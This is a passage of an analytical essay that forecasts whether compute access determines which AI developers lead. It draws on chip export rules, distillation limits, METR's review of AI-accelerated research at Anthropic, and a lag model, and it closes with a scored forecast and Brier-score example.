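- OpenAI and Anthropic are making distillation harder, so Chinese developers may lose chips and a source of training data together.
- The freed chips may go to their competitors. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand.
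- A shortage may push developers towards cheaper methods. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.
- The rule itself may change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can also grant licences, so the actual cut could be much smaller than the rule suggests.

The easiest mistake would be to blame the chip rule for a slowdown caused by the loss of distillation. Comparing Chinese developers could help separate the two causes. If chips are the cause, developers that rented most of their compute abroad should slow down most, while those that already relied on chips inside China should hardly be affected. To make this comparison, outsiders would need better figures than they have now, especially for Moonshot.

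### A small developer in front

A developer with a quarter of the leader's compute will sometimes have the better model even if compute is decisive. With the variation in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, it should win about one comparison in four, so a single impressive release is a poor test. If there are three rounds of releases in a year and luck is independent each time, the smaller developer would win all three less than 2% of the time. Luck isn't fully independent, because a company with good methods tends to keep them, so the probability is between 2% and 25%.

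A year-long lead would also count against the diffusion explanation. Copying methods and training on a leader's outputs help a developer catch up, but Epoch AI argues that only inventing better methods gives it much chance of overtaking the leader. A small developer leading for a year would therefore be one of the few observations that could support irrelevance over both of the other explanations.

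No developer with so little compute has done this. How much that counts against irrelevance depends on how many have seriously tried. Suppose there are ten serious developers, half of them with a quarter or less of the leader's compute, and each is equally likely to take the lead. The chance that four leads in a row go to the half with more compute is 1 in 16. However, the companies with the most chips can usually also pay the most for researchers, so they might take the lead repeatedly even if the chips contributed little.

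The threshold of a full year is very high, and only GPT-4 has met it on the ECI. A more practical test is whether a developer with at most a quarter of the largest rival's compute can stay within a month of the top score for a year. To do so, it would need to get more than three times as much from each chip as the leader does. The measure should include private tests as well as the ECI, to guard against tuning. No developer meets the condition now, so the earliest possible result is the end of 2027.

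The main risk in interpreting such a result is that the developer has more compute than is publicly known. Moonshot almost certainly had more than its known 20,000 chips, and what looks like exceptional efficiency could turn out to come from a large cloud contract in another country. A small developer could also top the public rankings because the leaders had stopped releasing their best models.

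### When copying gets harder

If diffusion explains the close rivalry, Zhipu, Moonshot and other followers that train on leaders' outputs should fall further behind when leaders withhold models or block distillation. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic should change little, since neither seems to depend on the other's outputs to stay near the front. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five, losing it would add five to eight months to the follower's lag.

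The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is already a hint of this. Zhipu had planned to release it in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could now delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

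Zhipu was already behind schedule when the chip rule arrived, and data centres serving Chinese customers have until February to get licences. Models due between autumn 2026 and early spring 2027 should therefore show the effect of weaker distillation more clearly than the effect of fewer chips. However, this period is short, and some data centres may drop their Chinese customers before the February deadline.

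Open-weight models trail by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that distillation helped them most on well-known tests. If so, losing distillation should increase their lag on public benchmarks, bringing it closer to their lag on private ones, whereas a general shortage of compute should increase both lags.

A reasonable threshold is a five-month rise in the average release-day lag of the followers that relied most on distillation, measured over two releases each, which would take about a year. A wider gap would show that copying had mattered, but testing whether compute matters requires looking at the gaps that remain. If compute is decisive, followers should end up ranked roughly by compute, with those at a tenth of the leader's level about 11 months behind. If it is irrelevant, their order should reflect the quality of their research instead.

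If followers fall behind because the leader withholds its stronger models, public rankings may hide the gap by showing them catching up with the weaker model that the leader still sells. Ruling this out would require scores from outside evaluators with access to unreleased models.

### When compute buys researchers

AI agents now do some of the research at AI companies. By Heim's reasoning, a company with four times its rival's compute can run about four times as many of these agents, even though it does not have four times as many good researchers.

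METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence so far. The evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4.

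*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

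OpenAI's figures describe individual tasks. In October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also covers experiments, the company's own capability index, and how researchers spend their time.

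Coding agents are starting to use large amounts of compute. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That can't last long, since use that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. But if 1,000 researchers each used $23,000 worth a day, the yearly total would be $8.4 billion, about a sixth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

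A small change to the lag formula shows what could follow. Suppose AI does the research, and a developer with r times its rival's compute runs r times as many AI researchers. Its algorithmic efficiency then grows at the rate

g_a × r^λ

where g_a is the follower's rate and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0, they add nothing. If λ is 1, twice as many produce twice the progress. The true value is probably between the two, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share chips for their experiments.

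The table uses λ = 0.5, with the follower's compute growing fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold. It assumes that nobody copies anything.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag at the start, in months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 | 23 | 34 |

The lag keeps growing even though the compute ratio never changes. Epoch AI also warns that AI-run research could widen the gap between compute-rich and compute-poor developers even if the difference in their compute stays fixed.

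This could happen even if the irrelevance explanation has been right until now. If compute had no direct effect on model quality and the two developers started level, the one with four times the compute would still be a year ahead after one year, purely because its methods improved twice as fast. Evidence from 2023 to 2026 can't rule that out, since people did most of the research then.

Two things could prevent it. λ could be close to zero, perhaps because progress depends on a few good ideas that extra agents don't find any sooner. Or the leader's discoveries could keep leaking to rivals, which would shorten the lag again. Anthropic's redactions suggest it considers leaks a real possibility and is trying to prevent them.

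One could test this by tracking each developer's ECI gap to the leader for two years, starting in 2027, and selecting pairs whose compute ratio stayed roughly constant. For a fourfold ratio, a gap that grew by at least four points a year would favour the view that compute is decisive (the table implies about six). The gap should be measured in points rather than months, because a general speed-up in progress shortens every lag in months even when no developer has gained on another.

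METR's result suggests that AI is speeding up research at one company, which probably had less compute than OpenAI when the acceleration began. It doesn't show that a company with more compute gets a larger speed-up, which the decisiveness thesis requires.

### A forecast that can be scored

The two main explanations disagree most about a tenfold gap in compute, so a forecast should be about developers with a tenth of the leader's compute or less. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly from developers with little compute, were on average eight ECI points below the leader. The decisiveness thesis predicts 13 points for a tenfold gap. A threshold of 11 is slightly more than halfway between them. The forecast is:

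In 2028, the best model from any developer with a tenth or less of the leading developer's compute will be, on average, at least 11 ECI points below the best model overall.

These rules settle it:

1. A developer qualifies if its compute at the end of 2027 was at most a tenth of the highest figure for any AI developer. The source is Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), in the version available on 31 January 2029. Epoch intends this dataset to cover competitive developers with fewer resources, such as the leading Chinese labs. If it has no figure for a developer, Epoch's figures for compute spending in 2027 decide.
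2. On the first day of each month of 2028, subtract the highest ECI score among qualifying developers' released models from the highest score of any released model. Average the 12 results.
3. If Epoch changes the scale, convert the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
4. The forecast is void if nobody qualifies or if Epoch stops publishing the index.

A reasonable probability for the forecast is 60% if compute is decisive and copying does little, 25% if compute is decisive but copying offsets much of it, and 10% if compute is irrelevant. The first figure isn't higher because the forecast concerns the best of several small developers, which is likely to be unusually efficient. Giving the three possibilities weights of 35%, 40% and 25% yields an overall probability of about one in three.

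| | Weight now | If the forecast comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute decisive, little copying | 35% | 63% | 21% |
| Compute decisive, much copying | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Compute irrelevant | 25% | 7% | 34% |

The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of one in three scores 0.44 if the gap reaches 11 points and 0.11 if it doesn't. Someone certain that compute decides the race could say 90%, and would score 0.01 if the gap reaches 11 points and 0.81 if it doesn't.
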